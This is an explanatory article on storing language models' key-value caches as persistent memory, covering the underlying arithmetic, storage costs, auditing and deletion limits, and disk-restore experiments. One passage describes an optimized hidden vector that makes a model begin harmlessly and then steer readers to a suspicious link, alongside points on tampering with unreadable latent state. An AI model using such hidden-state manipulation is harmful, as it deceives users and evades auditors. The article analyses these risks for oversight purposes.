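# Cached internal states as persistent memory in language models, and the safety questions they raise

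## What a language model stores while it reads

A language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. As it processes its input, the model computes long lists of numbers for every piece of text and holds them in memory until the answer is complete. The largest store of these numbers is the key-value cache, or KV cache. Serving software used to discard the cache at the end of each request, but it can also save it to disk and load it again weeks later. Researchers have begun to treat saved caches and similar internal states as a form of memory for AI systems. This raises the practical question of whether such states work as memory at all, and the safety question of how human oversight changes when a system's memory consists of numbers instead of sentences.

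When a user asks a personal assistant what the two of them decided last month about a holiday, an ordinary assistant finds the old transcript, or notes on it, and puts that text into the model's input, where the model has to process it from the start. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) proposes storing the transcript of each session, or continuous conversation, together with the KV cache that the model computes from it. To answer the user, the system would load the cache and append the question, and the model would respond as though it had just read the conversation. The transcript would remain the record, so the assistant could go back to reading the text if the cache were lost or a new version of the model made it useless. Kfir and Kfir have calculated the resources the design would need but have not yet measured how well it answers questions.

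An operator who keeps the transcript can recompute everything in an unaltered cache. If someone compresses, trains or edits the cache, or discards the transcript, the cached vectors may become the only record of what the assistant remembers.

### From text to keys and values

A model processes text in units called tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kfir and Kfir use a figure of about 1.33 tokens per English word. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available Meta model used as an example in much of this research, has 32 layers. Each layer transforms the vectors using weights, which are numbers set during training.

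Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer's layers move information between tokens by a computation called attention. From each token's vector the layer computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

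output(t) = Σ a(t,i) · value(i), over all tokens i up to t

where a(t,i) is proportional to exp(query(t) · key(i) / √d), and d is the length of a key. In "Marta left her keys at the office, so she went back", the query at "she" might match the key at "Marta" closely, and the value stored at "Marta" would then contribute heavily to the new vector for "she". Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, take up a comparison from cognitive science in which keys are retrieval addresses and values are the content stored there. A layer runs this computation several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries.

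Because the sum covers only the current token and earlier ones, later text cannot change an earlier token's key or value. The software can therefore compute each pair once and keep it. After the first layer, a token's vector also contains information from the tokens before it, so the key and value at "she" depend on the whole sentence up to that point. The cached pairs for a passage thus reflect the text before it as well as the passage itself, and moving them behind a different opening changes what the model computes.

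Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, divide the work of answering a request into two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole input and stores a key and a value for each token in each layer. The attention computation in this phase grows with the square of the input's length. In the second, generation, the model produces one token at a time. At each step, it compares the new token's query with all the cached keys and adds one new key and value per layer to the cache. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), without the cache the model would have to recompute the keys and values of all previous tokens at every step.

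The cache began as a way to save computation, but generating text with it still requires reading a lot of cached data. For a prompt of S tokens and an answer of T tokens, the hardware reads TS + T(T−1)/2 cached positions in total. Li and colleagues calculate that when a model with 70 billion weights reads 128,000 tokens and writes 32,000, this single request produces about 1.5 petabytes of traffic.

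### Stateless models and the appearance of memory

A conversation does not change the model's weights, so once the server frees the cache, nothing of the exchange remains in the model. Engineers call such a system stateless. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as natively stateless, meaning that each run is independent of the last.

Developers who build on commercial models deal with this directly. Anthropic, in *Using the Messages API*, tells them that the interface is stateless by default and that their program must send the full conversation history with every request. The earlier replies in that history need not be genuine. A developer may write them, and Claude, Anthropic's model, will continue from them, since it has no other record to compare them with. OpenAI, in *Conversation state*, likewise calls each text-generation request "independent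 and stateless". Both companies also offer to hold the conversation on their own servers, which spares the developer from sending it again. OpenAI nonetheless bills every earlier token in a chain of responses as input, which fits a picture in which the old conversation goes back into the model each time. (Providers do reuse the caches of repeated openings for a while, a feature known as prompt caching.)

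Products that seem to remember their users mostly do so by feeding stored text back to the model. ChatGPT gained a list of saved memories in April 2024, and a year later an upgrade let it draw on all of a user's past chats. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) observed that it could now behave "as if it has recall" of them. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the current mechanism, in which a background process synthesizes a memory state from many conversations and supplies context to new chats. The process also revises entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement that the user went there in July 2026. Anthropic's *Memory tool* for developers is simpler. Claude writes files to a directory and reads them back when they are needed for a task. In these systems, the model stays the same between conversations and only its input changes.

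Notes lose information, which is part of the case for storing something richer. Kfir and Kfir cite LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. On 97 of its questions, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 0.918 with the full history in its input, while ChatGPT running the same model with its own memory feature scored 0.577. This compares whole products, so it does not isolate the cause. Reading the full history also does not always score higher. In a test by the memory company Zep, the company's retrieval system scored 71.2% and full-history reading scored 60.2%. Even at face value, the LongMemEval gap supports keeping complete transcripts, and an exact cache of the same transcript would make the model faster but no more accurate.

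### Text, parametric and latent memory

Hu and colleagues sort the memory of AI systems by the form in which it exists. Text memory (their term is token-level) is readable text that goes back into the model's input. Parametric memory consists of changes to the weights. Latent memory consists of internal vectors kept between uses, such as KV caches, the hidden states that pass between layers, or special memory tokens produced by a trained encoder. *MAPLE* (2026) illustrates the division with a user called Sarah, who likes code examples better than prose, and *NextMem* (2026) expresses it in formulas that show where each form enters the computation. In simplified notation, with θ for the model's weights:

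| Form | What the system keeps about Sarah | How it enters the model |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The note "prefers code examples over prose explanations" | LLM(θ; instructions, question, note) |
| Parametric | Weights adjusted so that technical answers come by default | LLM(θ + Δθ; instructions, question) |
| Latent | Vectors computed from her conversations | LLM(θ; instructions, question, vectors) |

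Text is the easiest of these forms of memory to inspect, correct and move to another model, and an investigator can trace a decision back to a particular note. Changes to the weights affect the model's behavior without any lookup, but they can't be inspected or traced in the same way. Latent memory leaves the weights unchanged, but it is stored as numbers that a person can't read as text.

Hu and colleagues group latent memories by origin. Some systems reuse raw caches, which loses no information but takes up a lot of space. Others prune or compress existing caches, which can lose information and makes the results harder to verify. Still others train a component to generate new, compact vectors, whose content can drift over many cycles of reading and rewriting.

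Researchers use the term "parametric memory" in different ways. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classes both KV caches and weights as parametric, on the grounds that both belong to the model's internal computation. A narrower usage counts only changed weights. This has the practical advantage of distinguishing cache files, which an operator can delete without changing the model, from facts stored in the weights, which are much harder to remove.

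In the same survey, Han and colleagues argue that a cache is by default working memory, the store a system uses for its current task. It becomes long-term memory only when someone explicitly stores it, retrieves it and reuses it across sessions. By this definition, a cache that is saved to disk but never loaded is not yet long-term memory, and neither is one that a server holds while the user thinks about a reply. The assistant that Kfir and Kfir propose would meet the definition. So do the systems that Yan, Mao and Guo (2026) group together as long-term latent memory in *MemDefrag*, which keep a persistent pool of hidden states for every layer and add to it as new knowledge arrives.

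### The size of a cache

Storage is the first obstacle to keeping caches for months. For a standard transformer the arithmetic is simple:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores a key and a value. "KV heads" counts the heads that have keys and values of their own, often fewer than the query heads, since many models let several query heads share one set to save space. The head dimension is the length of each key or value. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and it normally uses 2 bytes per number:

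2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

A conversation of 10,000 tokens produces a cache of about 1.3 gigabytes. The same conversation takes up roughly 45 kilobytes as plain text, using Kfir and Kfir's planning figure of 4.5 bytes per token, so the cache is about 29,000 times larger.

Despite that ratio, an exact cache adds no information to the text, because it consists of intermediate results that the model could compute again with the same weights. Its size still affects storage and loading time. At an assumed 30,000 tokens a day, one user's caches from this small model would fill about 1.44 terabytes a year, against some 49 megabytes of text. Kfir and Kfir estimate that just moving a year's worth into working memory would take almost five minutes at 5 gigabytes per second, so an assistant could hardly consult all of it for each question. Larger models need more storage per token,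 with Llama-3.3-70B using 327,680 bytes, but a model's design can reduce the amount. DeepSeek-V2-Lite needs about 31,000 bytes because it keeps a compressed vector in place of full keys and values. These storage and loading demands explain much of the interest in compaction, which replaces a long cache with a shorter one meant to produce nearly the same behaviour.

Some models avoid part of the growth by using a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates with each token. The state takes up no more room for a long conversation than for a short one, but it keeps no separate record of each token, and no entry in it corresponds to a given sentence. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers, which do store entries for each token. Kimi Linear, one of the designs that Kfir and Kfir examine, has 20 recurrent layers and 7 attention layers, and its cache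 grows by only about 8,000 bytes per token on top of the fixed block.

### Control, auditability and retention

Any stored memory raises three safety questions: who can change it (control), who can tell what it contains (auditability), and what remains in it unintentionally (retention). Text memory does not resolve these questions perfectly either, so it is a fair standard of comparison for memory stored as vectors.

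A ChatGPT user can open the memory summary and type a correction. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) lists difficulty of editing among the drawbacks of latent memory. A cache file holds numbers, with no sentence such as "the user is vegetarian" to find and correct. Anyone with write access to the file can still change those numbers, by accident or on purpose. To detect such changes, Kfir and Kfir use separate integrity hashes, short fingerprints that reveal later alteration, for the transcript and the cache. If the cache fails its check, the system rebuilds it from the verified text, which is possible only if the text has been kept.

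Even memory stored as text is not fully auditable. OpenAI warns in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the summary may leave out details the system can use, and that the sources listed under a reply may not show every factor behind it. Latent memory is harder to audit. Han and colleagues group caches and weights together as memory inside the model, and rate this kind as having the weakest support for auditability and deletion of those they compare. That rating seems too sweeping for caches, because an auditor who has the transcript of an exact cache can read it and recompute the cache to check that the two agree. This check isn't available to an auditor who has only a compressed or trained state, and there is no comparable one.

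Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. A saved cache is another copy to track down, since deleting the transcript does not delete it. Nor can an operator remove one sentence from a cache just by deleting that sentence's entries, because the model also used that sentence to compute the later keys and values. Hu and colleagues recommend latent memory for sensitive information because people cannot easily read it, which they think offers some protection. That protection is doubtful for an ordinary KV cache, because an intruder could consult it just as Kfir and Kfir's assistant would, by loading the file into the matching model and asking a question.

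## What theory says about saving and reusing that state

Suppose a personal assistant saves the KV cache of a conversation in March and loads it in June to answer a question. Whether the model responds as it would after rereading the March transcript is partly a mathematical question. Kfir and Kfir's exactness lemma is that restoring a session's cache and appending a question is identical to a full prefill of the session and question together, as long as the restored run matches the original in several respects and the arithmetic has no rounding error.

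### Why restoring equals rereading

The lemma follows from the rule that later text cannot change an earlier token's key or value. Appending a question to a session therefore leaves the session's keys and values unchanged, and the question's tokens use nothing else from the session. The result is the same whether the software has just computed them or read them from a disk.

Kfir and Kfir's lemma assumes the same complete prefix, weights, attention masks and native state, with continued positions. They present these conditions as sufficient for equality, but not necessary. A cache that breaks one may still give usable answers, but the lemma no longer applies.

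The complete prefix includes any instructions that come before the conversation, since the conversation's keys and values depend on them. If a developer changes "answer briefly" to "answer in detail" and reuses the old conversation cache after the new instruction, the model still uses keys and values it computed under the old one.

Many models encode a token's position by rotating its key and query, so a cached session only works correctly if new tokens get the right positions. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rotation angle for the i-th pair of numbers in a key as p · b^(−2i/d), where p is the token's position, d is the length of the key and b is a fixed base, typically 10,000. Queries rotate the same way, so the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between their tokens. A cached session of N tokens occupies positions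 0 to N−1, so the question has to start at N. If the software numbers the question from 0, the rotations encode the wrong distances. Changing b after saving the cache also breaks the match, because new queries then rotate at a different rate from the stored keys.

An attention mask determines which earlier tokens each token can draw on. In 29 of the 34 layers of Google's Gemma 3-4B, a sliding window limits each token to a recent stretch of text. Qasim and colleagues recomputed the model's keys and values with a shortcut that ignored the window and its position numbering. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about chance level. But rerunning the model on the whole input in the ordinary way produced the same 30 tokens of output as the cached run.

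The last condition is that the software restores the state as the model computed it, without rounding it to fewer bits or removing parts of it. For a hybrid model, this applies to the fixed-size recurrent state as well as the entries for each token. A cache in the right 16-bit format may have been converted to 8 bits and back, so checking the file's label is not enough.

### Why a model update makes old caches unusable

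The model produces each query and key by multiplying a token's vector by a matrix of weights, W_q for queries and W_k for keys. Write h(i) for the vector of token i as it enters a layer. Leaving out the position rotations and some rescaling, the score between tokens i and j is

score(i, j) = h(i) · W_q · W_kᵀ · h(j)ᵀ / √d

Training adjusts the query matrix W_q and the key matrix W_k together, so that their product gives high scores to useful pairs of tokens. When an updated model loads an old cache, it computes the query with the new W_q and compares it with keys from the old W_k. Training never fitted these two matrices to each other. The old keys were also computed from vectors h(j) that every earlier layer produced with its old weights.

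If an update keeps the model's dimensions, the old cache file still loads, so the mismatch is harder to notice than between models with different dimensions. A cache from Llama-3.1-8B, for example, would not fit Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has fewer layers and KV heads. After a very small update, the old cache might work almost as well as before, but the lemma does not bound the error.

Kfir and Kfir also discard a cache when the prompt template or other settings change, or when the tokenizer changes, since the same text may then become different tokens. The operator must then prefill every affected session again from its text. At 30,000 tokens a day, that is about 11 million tokens for each year of conversations. In practice, the design ties the assistant to one reading model for as long as it relies on the stored caches. An operator who kept only the caches, and not the text, cannot move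 to a new model this way.

### What an exact cache contains

Qasim and colleagues explain why an exact cache saves computation but holds no information beyond the text it was computed from. Given the vectors of all tokens at any one layer, the keys and values add no information about the next token. At the input to the first layer, those vectors are just the tokens' entries in a lookup table, so the text alone provides the same information as the cache.

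They checked the claim on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion weights. In every layer with full attention, the keys and values they recomputed from the internal vectors exactly matched the cached ones. All six models generated the same 30 tokens with and without the cache, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without it.

The text of a cache here means everything the model read, including system instructions and tool outputs. The user may see a shorter transcript, in which case the cache contains information that the transcript lacks.

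In another experiment, Qasim and colleagues asked a small model what language people speak in France, then replaced its internal vectors with those from a question about the capital of Australia. The model answered "Canberra" no matter which of the 30 layers they used for the swap. After such a replacement, the written question no longer affects the answer, so a person who can replace a model's state can determine its output without changing the text.

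### Where the equality fails

Several common ways of handling a cache violate the conditions. They differ in whether someone with the text could still reproduce the stored numbers, which matters for auditing.

| What happens to the cache | Effect | Can an operator with the text reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization: the software stores each number in fewer bits | Small errors throughout the cache | Yes, by rereading the text and rounding in the same way |
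| The software drops some tokens | New tokens cannot draw on the missing entries | Yes, with a record of which tokens it dropped |
| Compaction | The shorter cache only approximates the behaviour of the original | Only by repeating the procedure with the same settings |
| Someone trains vectors directly | The vectors need not match any text | Only by repeating the training, including its data and random choices |
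| Someone edits the numbers | The cache no longer matches its text | Only with a record of the edit |
| The software joins caches of separately read texts | The second text's entries take no account of the first | Yes, by reading the texts separately and joining them again |
| The operator loses the source text | The cache still works, but nobody can check it against the text | The text is gone |

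A quantized cache is therefore inexact, but it can still be checked. Kfir and Kfir accept quantization if tests on the particular model show that it does little harm. They reject dropping tokens as a way of storing memory because their design is meant to preserve all the evidence, and a passage that seemed unimportant may be needed to answer a later question.

Joining caches from separate sessions fails in a less obvious way. Suppose one session records that Marta has moved to Lisbon, and a second begins "She likes the new flat". If the model read the second session on its own, the cache entries at "She" contain nothing about Marta, and placing the first cache in front does not change them. Both caches also number their tokens from 0, so their positions overlap. According to Kfir and Kfir, a system called CacheBlend restores quality by recomputing some of the entries. Their own design uses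 the original text instead when a question requires reading several sessions together.

### Why deleting an entry does not delete its influence

Consider a layer in which each value is a single number. The last of three tokens attends to the three tokens with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and their values are 1, 4 and 2. The attention output is

0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.8

Had the middle token never existed, the other two weights would have to add up to one. Keeping their proportions, they become 0.4 and 0.6, and the output is

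0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6

Suppose an operator deletes the middle token's key and value from every layer of the finished cache. A new question can no longer draw on them directly. But the 2.8 has already gone into the last token's vector, which the next layer used to compute the last token's key and value. Those entries remain in the cache and differ from the ones an output of 1.6 would have produced.

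The first layer is an exception. Its entries depend only on each token and its position, because the model computes them before any attention takes place. In Llama-3.1-8B, later entries in the other 31 layers can carry traces of the deleted token. Even in the first layer, the later keys keep the rotations for their old positions.

To remove the token completely, the operator has to delete it from the text and prefill everything after it again. Entries before the deletion remain valid. In *KV Cache Invalidation*, vinidlidoo writes that chat services rarely edit old messages because changing an early message takes much more computation than adding one at the end. The arithmetic shows only that some influence survives, so experiments are needed to find out whether a model can still use it.

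### When outputs reveal the internal state

A user normally sees a model's words but not its internal vectors. Engineers call a system observable if its outputs are enough to determine its internal state. *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. It describes a model as working on a window of C tokens, in which each new output replaces the oldest token. After C steps, the window contains only tokens the user has seen. A user who knows the starting prompt knows the whole window from the beginning, and with the model's weights can compute every internal vector.

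The result depends on the model feeding only words back to itself. An earlier version of the paper, *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024), proves that the result can fail if the model feeds back arbitrary vectors. It constructs a system whose state moves within a region where every point produces the same word, so an observer learns nothing from the output. This shows that such systems are possible, but not that a typical model with vector memory is one.

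Hidden prompts break observability in ordinary models too. Liu and colleagues placed one of 100 hidden tokens in front of a user's prompt and had the model always choose its most likely next word. In the worst cases, 35% of the hidden tokens produced identical output in GPT-2 and 20% did in LLaMA-2-7B, even over outputs of up to 100 tokens. With hidden vectors that corresponded to no single word, the figures were 70% for GPT-2 and 15% for LLaMA-2-7B. They also built a simple "fading memory", which carried a blend of the model's most likely next words forward as a vector. Up to 80% of the memory settings were indistinguishable for GPT-2, and up to 30% for LLaMA-2-7B.

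An observer can better distinguish hidden tokens by choosing the input. For GPT-2, an optimized input reduced the largest indistinguishable group to about 1% of 1,000 hidden tokens. An attacker can also optimize the hidden vector. Liu and colleagues found one that made LLaMA-2-7B begin its answer exactly as it would have with a harmless prompt, then direct the reader to a suspicious link. The search took less than ten minutes on old consumer graphics cards.

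Both models are small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the difficulty is more general, because many different internal states can produce the same few words. A restored cache is a hidden prompt to anyone who has not seen the underlying text. An auditor without a transcript could watch the outputs for a while and still be unable to rule out behaviour that appears later.

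### Why a raw state is as sensitive as its text

Someone who obtains the vectors themselves is in a much stronger position than someone who sees only the output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different inputs almost surely give different internal states:

if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ), with probability one

where s and s′ are token sequences, θ is the set of trained weights and r is the last token's vector at the end of the network. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective.

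The theorem covers transformers with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length. It assumes that every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly near any point. The starting weights must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a bell curve, and training must consist of a finite number of ordinary gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

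The proof starts with the squared distance between the final vectors of two different inputs, treated as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a nonzero polynomial has only finitely many roots. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a choice of weights for which the distance is not zero, which excludes the first case. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two inputs the same final vector. That probability remains zero after training, because training steps cannot compress a region that has volume into a set that has none. There are only finitely many pairs of inputs up to the maximum length, so the result holds for all of them at once.

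*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues that language models are invertible when their inputs are real token sequences, but not when their inputs are arbitrary vectors. Some parts of a transformer do discard information. Normalization, for example, gives the same result for a vector and for twice that vector. But real token sequences are isolated points in a very large space, and the network can keep them apart even though it merges other points.

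A designer could still force a collision, for instance by giving two words identical entries in the lookup table. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of inputs on each of six models and found no collisions, which they defined as differences below 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair differed by 0.001 in the first layer and by 0.62 in the last. They also found no collisions after rounding the weights of several models to 4 bits, a case the theorem does not cover.

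The theorem assumes that vectors contain real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers store each number in a limited number of bits. The last vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so a single vector can't distinguish all possible sequences of more than about 3,900 tokens. A full KV cache avoids this limit in practice because it stores over a million bits per token.

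A text that is identifiable in principle may still be hard to recover. If an attacker has the vectors for every position in a layer, they can search for the text one token at a time, because each vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone as an open problem. An unaltered KV cache contains more information than that vector. Its first-layer values depend only on the tokens themselves, so someone with the model's weights could compute the value for each token in the vocabulary and look for matches.

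Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a service which stores internal states is handling its users' exact words, and that the same data-protection duties should apply. They contrast this with the 2024 argument by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights are not personal data. That argument concerned training data, which reaches the weights only through a long process of averaging, so it does not apply to the state from one user's conversation. Their conclusion seems right for a raw cache. How much text survives in a compacted or trained state depends on the method and cannot be determined from the theorem.

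### Rounding on real hardware

All these results assume exact arithmetic, or at least the same operations in the same order. Computers round after each step, so the order of addition can change a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then 1 gives about 1.008. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives exactly 1, and the 0.0027 is then too small to change it.

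Such differences usually don't affect the output, but when two candidate words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. Yuan and colleagues ran the same prompts in 12 hardware configurations, always picking the most likely word. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, but it did not vary with 32-bit arithmetic. Accuracy varied much less for models that wrote shorter answers.

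Identical requests to one server can also give different results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* starts with a test in which a graphics processor repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gets identical bits each time. According to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the main cause of variation is changing server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together and therefore the order in which it adds numbers. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the order of operations fixed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that does this while reusing cached prefixes.

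*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared cached and uncached runs on the same hardware in a 16-bit format and reports that all 31,500 pairs diverged. Rounding probably does not explain that figure. The models solved fewer than 7% of the school mathematics problems in every condition, and the word probabilities in the two runs differed enormously, which suggests that the runs also differed in some other way. In a smaller test in the same paper, the probabilities were much closer and the chosen token changed about 1% of the time. With 32-bit arithmetic it never changed. The 1% figure is more plausible, and it is compatible with the identical outputs that Qasim and colleagues found, since six outputs of 30 tokens could easily contain no changed tokens.

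Running the same text through a model again on ordinary hardware can produce a slightly different cache because of rounding, though saving and loading the file does not itself cause rounding errors. An auditor who compares a recomputed cache with the stored one therefore has to allow for small discrepancies, and their hashes will generally not match. Any tolerance also leaves some room for deliberate changes that are small enough to pass.

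### Equal answers and good answers

The exactness lemma compares a model reading a transcript with the same model using the restored cache. If the model would misread the transcript, it will make the same mistake with the cache. Kfir and Kfir point out that models use evidence from the middle of a long text less reliably, and that many cannot make full use of the input length their developers advertise. Restoring a cache corrects neither problem. The lemma also covers only one session at a time. An assistant that reads 50 cached sessions separately and combines the answers may miss a connection that it would have found by reading all 50 together.

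The lemma makes answer quality easier to test because, under its conditions, rereading each transcript gives the same answers as restoring each cache, apart from rounding. Kfir and Kfir therefore plan to run their first accuracy tests on plain text, before anyone builds the storage system.

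## Experiments that save a cache and restore it unchanged

Several groups have built software that writes KV caches to disk and loads them later, mostly to save computing time. Their experiments show that this works on hardware ranging from a laptop to a data centre, and that loading a cache is usually faster than processing the text again. Most of the experiments leave out other things a memory has to do, such as finding the right cache for a question.

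### How caches moved off the GPU

In 2024, serving software generally kept a conversation's cache in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) and deleted it once the user stopped writing. When the user sent another message, the model had to prefill the whole conversation again. Gao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Efficient Large Language Model Serving for Multi-turn Conversations with CachedAttention*, analysed over 90,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that this repetition could account for up to 99% of the prefill work. Their system moves the cache of an inactive conversation to the server's main memory or disk and loads it when the user returns. It loads the cache one layer at a time while the GPU is computing, so the GPU spends little time waiting. The system cut the time to the first token of a reply by up to 87% and the cost of running the model by up to 70%.

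Space was a serious constraint. LLaMA-65B, a Meta model from 2023, produced 5 GB of cache for 2,000 tokens. New caches of that size would fill the free memory of four GPUs in 14 seconds.

When a conversation exceeded the model's maximum input length, the software dropped the oldest messages. This changed the position of every remaining token, so the saved keys had the wrong rotations. CachedAttention therefore saves keys unrotated and rotates them for their current positions when it loads the cache, which lets it delete the oldest entries and keep the rest. As with any deletion from a cache, the remaining entries still carry some influence from the deleted messages.

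Commercial services soon adopted similar storage. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the serving platform for Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The platform pools spare main memory and solid-state disks across a GPU cluster to store caches, and it runs prefill and generation on separate machines. Together these changes allowed Kimi to handle 75% more requests.

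LMCache is an open-source library that lets any operator do something similar, including moving, compressing or deleting the cache for a given text. *LMCache* (Liu, Yao and colleagues at the company Tensormesh, 2025) reports that one customer got the first token 22–32% sooner by loading caches from remote storage than by prefilling. The advantage depends on the connection. In a test with recent GPUs and a network speed of 32 gigabits per second, loading was faster only for inputs of more than 256,000 tokens. Another customer could reuse saved caches for about 85% of its input, but only 45% when it shortened long inputs to their latest tokens, because the shortened inputs no longer began with the same text as the saved ones.

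### Preloading a set of documents

Many assistants answer questions about a document collection by retrieval, in which software searches for relevant passages and puts them into the model's input. *Don't Do RAG* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed an alternative called cache-augmented generation. The operator prefills all the documents once and saves the cache. The software appends each question to the cache, lets the model answer, and then removes the new entries so that the document cache is ready for the next question.

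The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B on collections of up to 64 documents, or 85,000 tokens. For the largest collection, generating an answer took 2.3 seconds with the saved cache and 92 seconds when the model had to read the documents again. Retrieval with three passages was faster still, at about 0.7 seconds, because the model had much less text to process.

The cached model and retrieval produced answers of similar quality. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, Chan and colleagues scored how similar each answer was to a reference answer. With 16 documents, the cached model scored 0.795 and the best retrieval system 0.768. With 64 documents, retrieval scored slightly higher, 0.754 to 0.741. The cached model read all the documents while the retrieval systems read only selected passages, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of caching itself. A direct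 test would have compared the cached model's answers with those of the same model rereading the documents, but Chan and colleagues compared only how long the two took.

The whole collection also has to fit into the model's input. They suggest the method for a small company's internal documents or a call centre, and consider it impractical for much larger collections.

### Separate caches for agents on a laptop

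Some applications run several agents, which are instances of a model with separate roles and conversation histories. On a laptop, their caches must share little memory. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Agent Memory Below the Prompt*, used a MacBook with an M4 Pro chip and 24 GB of memory, about 10 GB of which was available for caches. With Google's Gemma 3 12B and 8,000 tokens per agent, the caches of only three agents fit. If the software had removed an agent's cache to make room, the laptop needed 15.7 seconds to reread 4,000 tokens.

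Shkolnikov's system saves each agent's cache to its own file, which survives a restart. It stores each number in 4 bits and adds a scale and an offset for each group of 64 numbers. This reduces the cache to 28% of its 16-bit size, so 12 agents fit in memory instead of three.

With a 4,000-token cache loaded from disk, Gemma produced its first token in 0.58 seconds, 27 times faster than when it reread the text. At 32,000 tokens, loading the cache cut the time from 172 seconds to 1.8, a factor of 95. The paper's headline speedup of 136 times applies to a cache that was still in memory.

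These speedups are large partly because Shkolnikov's own software rereads text slowly. It took 10.2 seconds to reread 4,000 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B, while a competing program, vllm-mlx, took 4.4 seconds on the same laptop. Loading the saved cache took 0.29 seconds, which is 35 times faster than rereading with Shkolnikov's software but only 15 times faster than rereading with vllm-mlx. The competing program could restore a cache just as quickly if the cache was still in memory, but lost the cache when it restarted.

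Because the cache is rounded to 4 bits, the restored copy is nearly but not exactly the same as the original. Shkolnikov compared 16-bit and 4-bit caches on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. With the 4-bit cache, perplexity fell by 0.7% for Gemma, which is within measurement noise, and rose by 2.8% for Llama and 3.0% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

Those changes are small, but Shkolnikov measured them on windows of only 512 tokens, so they do not show whether a model can still recall a detail from 30,000 tokens earlier. In a further test, ten agents each read one encyclopedia article and later answered questions from their saved caches. Eight of ten Gemma responses passed an automatic check both when the agents first read the articles and when they answered from the caches. But the check covered only length, repetition and keywords, so it does not establish that the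 answers were correct.

### Fifty million tokens on disk

The largest test, reported in *Real Long-Term Memory for AI* (Schelpe, 2026), used software made by Schelpe's own company, Corbenic AI. It covered 50 million tokens of chat logs, program code, scientific papers and web pages, divided into 3,125 blocks of 16,000 tokens. Two Gemma 4 models, with 12 and 31 billion weights, each prefilled every block on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The software encrypted each block's cache, wrote it to a local disk and freed the GPU memory for the next block. At the reported speeds, this took about 40 minutes for the smaller model and 78 for the larger.

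Schelpe planted 100 records in the text, one every half million tokens, each with a four-digit code. Decoy records in the same format had other codes. The test software replaced names, dates and amounts throughout the text with random ones, so the models could not answer from their training data. Schelpe asked the questions only after the software had stored all the blocks.

Schelpe asked each model about 100 blocks, and the software restored all of them without recomputing any. The smaller model gave 82 of the 100 codes correctly and the larger model gave 98. Each wrong answer was another number from the same block. When Schelpe asked each model for 20 records that did not exist, neither made up a code.

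The count of 100 restored blocks comes from the server's record of how many tokens it did not have to recompute. Schelpe did not compare the restored numbers with the originals in this test, and refers to a companion paper for that comparison. The paper also gives no recall score for the same models reading the same blocks as text, which would have helped test Schelpe's view that the models caused the wrong answers. That view is plausible, since the larger model made far fewer mistakes.

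Restoring a block was 2.8 times faster than recomputing it for the smaller model and 4.3 times faster for the larger, and used 8.8 and 12.3 times less GPU energy. The speedup is much smaller than on Shkolnikov's laptop because an H100 can prefill text so quickly:

| Test | Model and hardware | Tokens | Rereading | Restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, V100 GPUs | 85,000 | 92 s | 2.3 s |
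| Shkolnikov | Gemma 3 12B, M4 Pro laptop | 4,000 | 15.7 s | 0.58 s |
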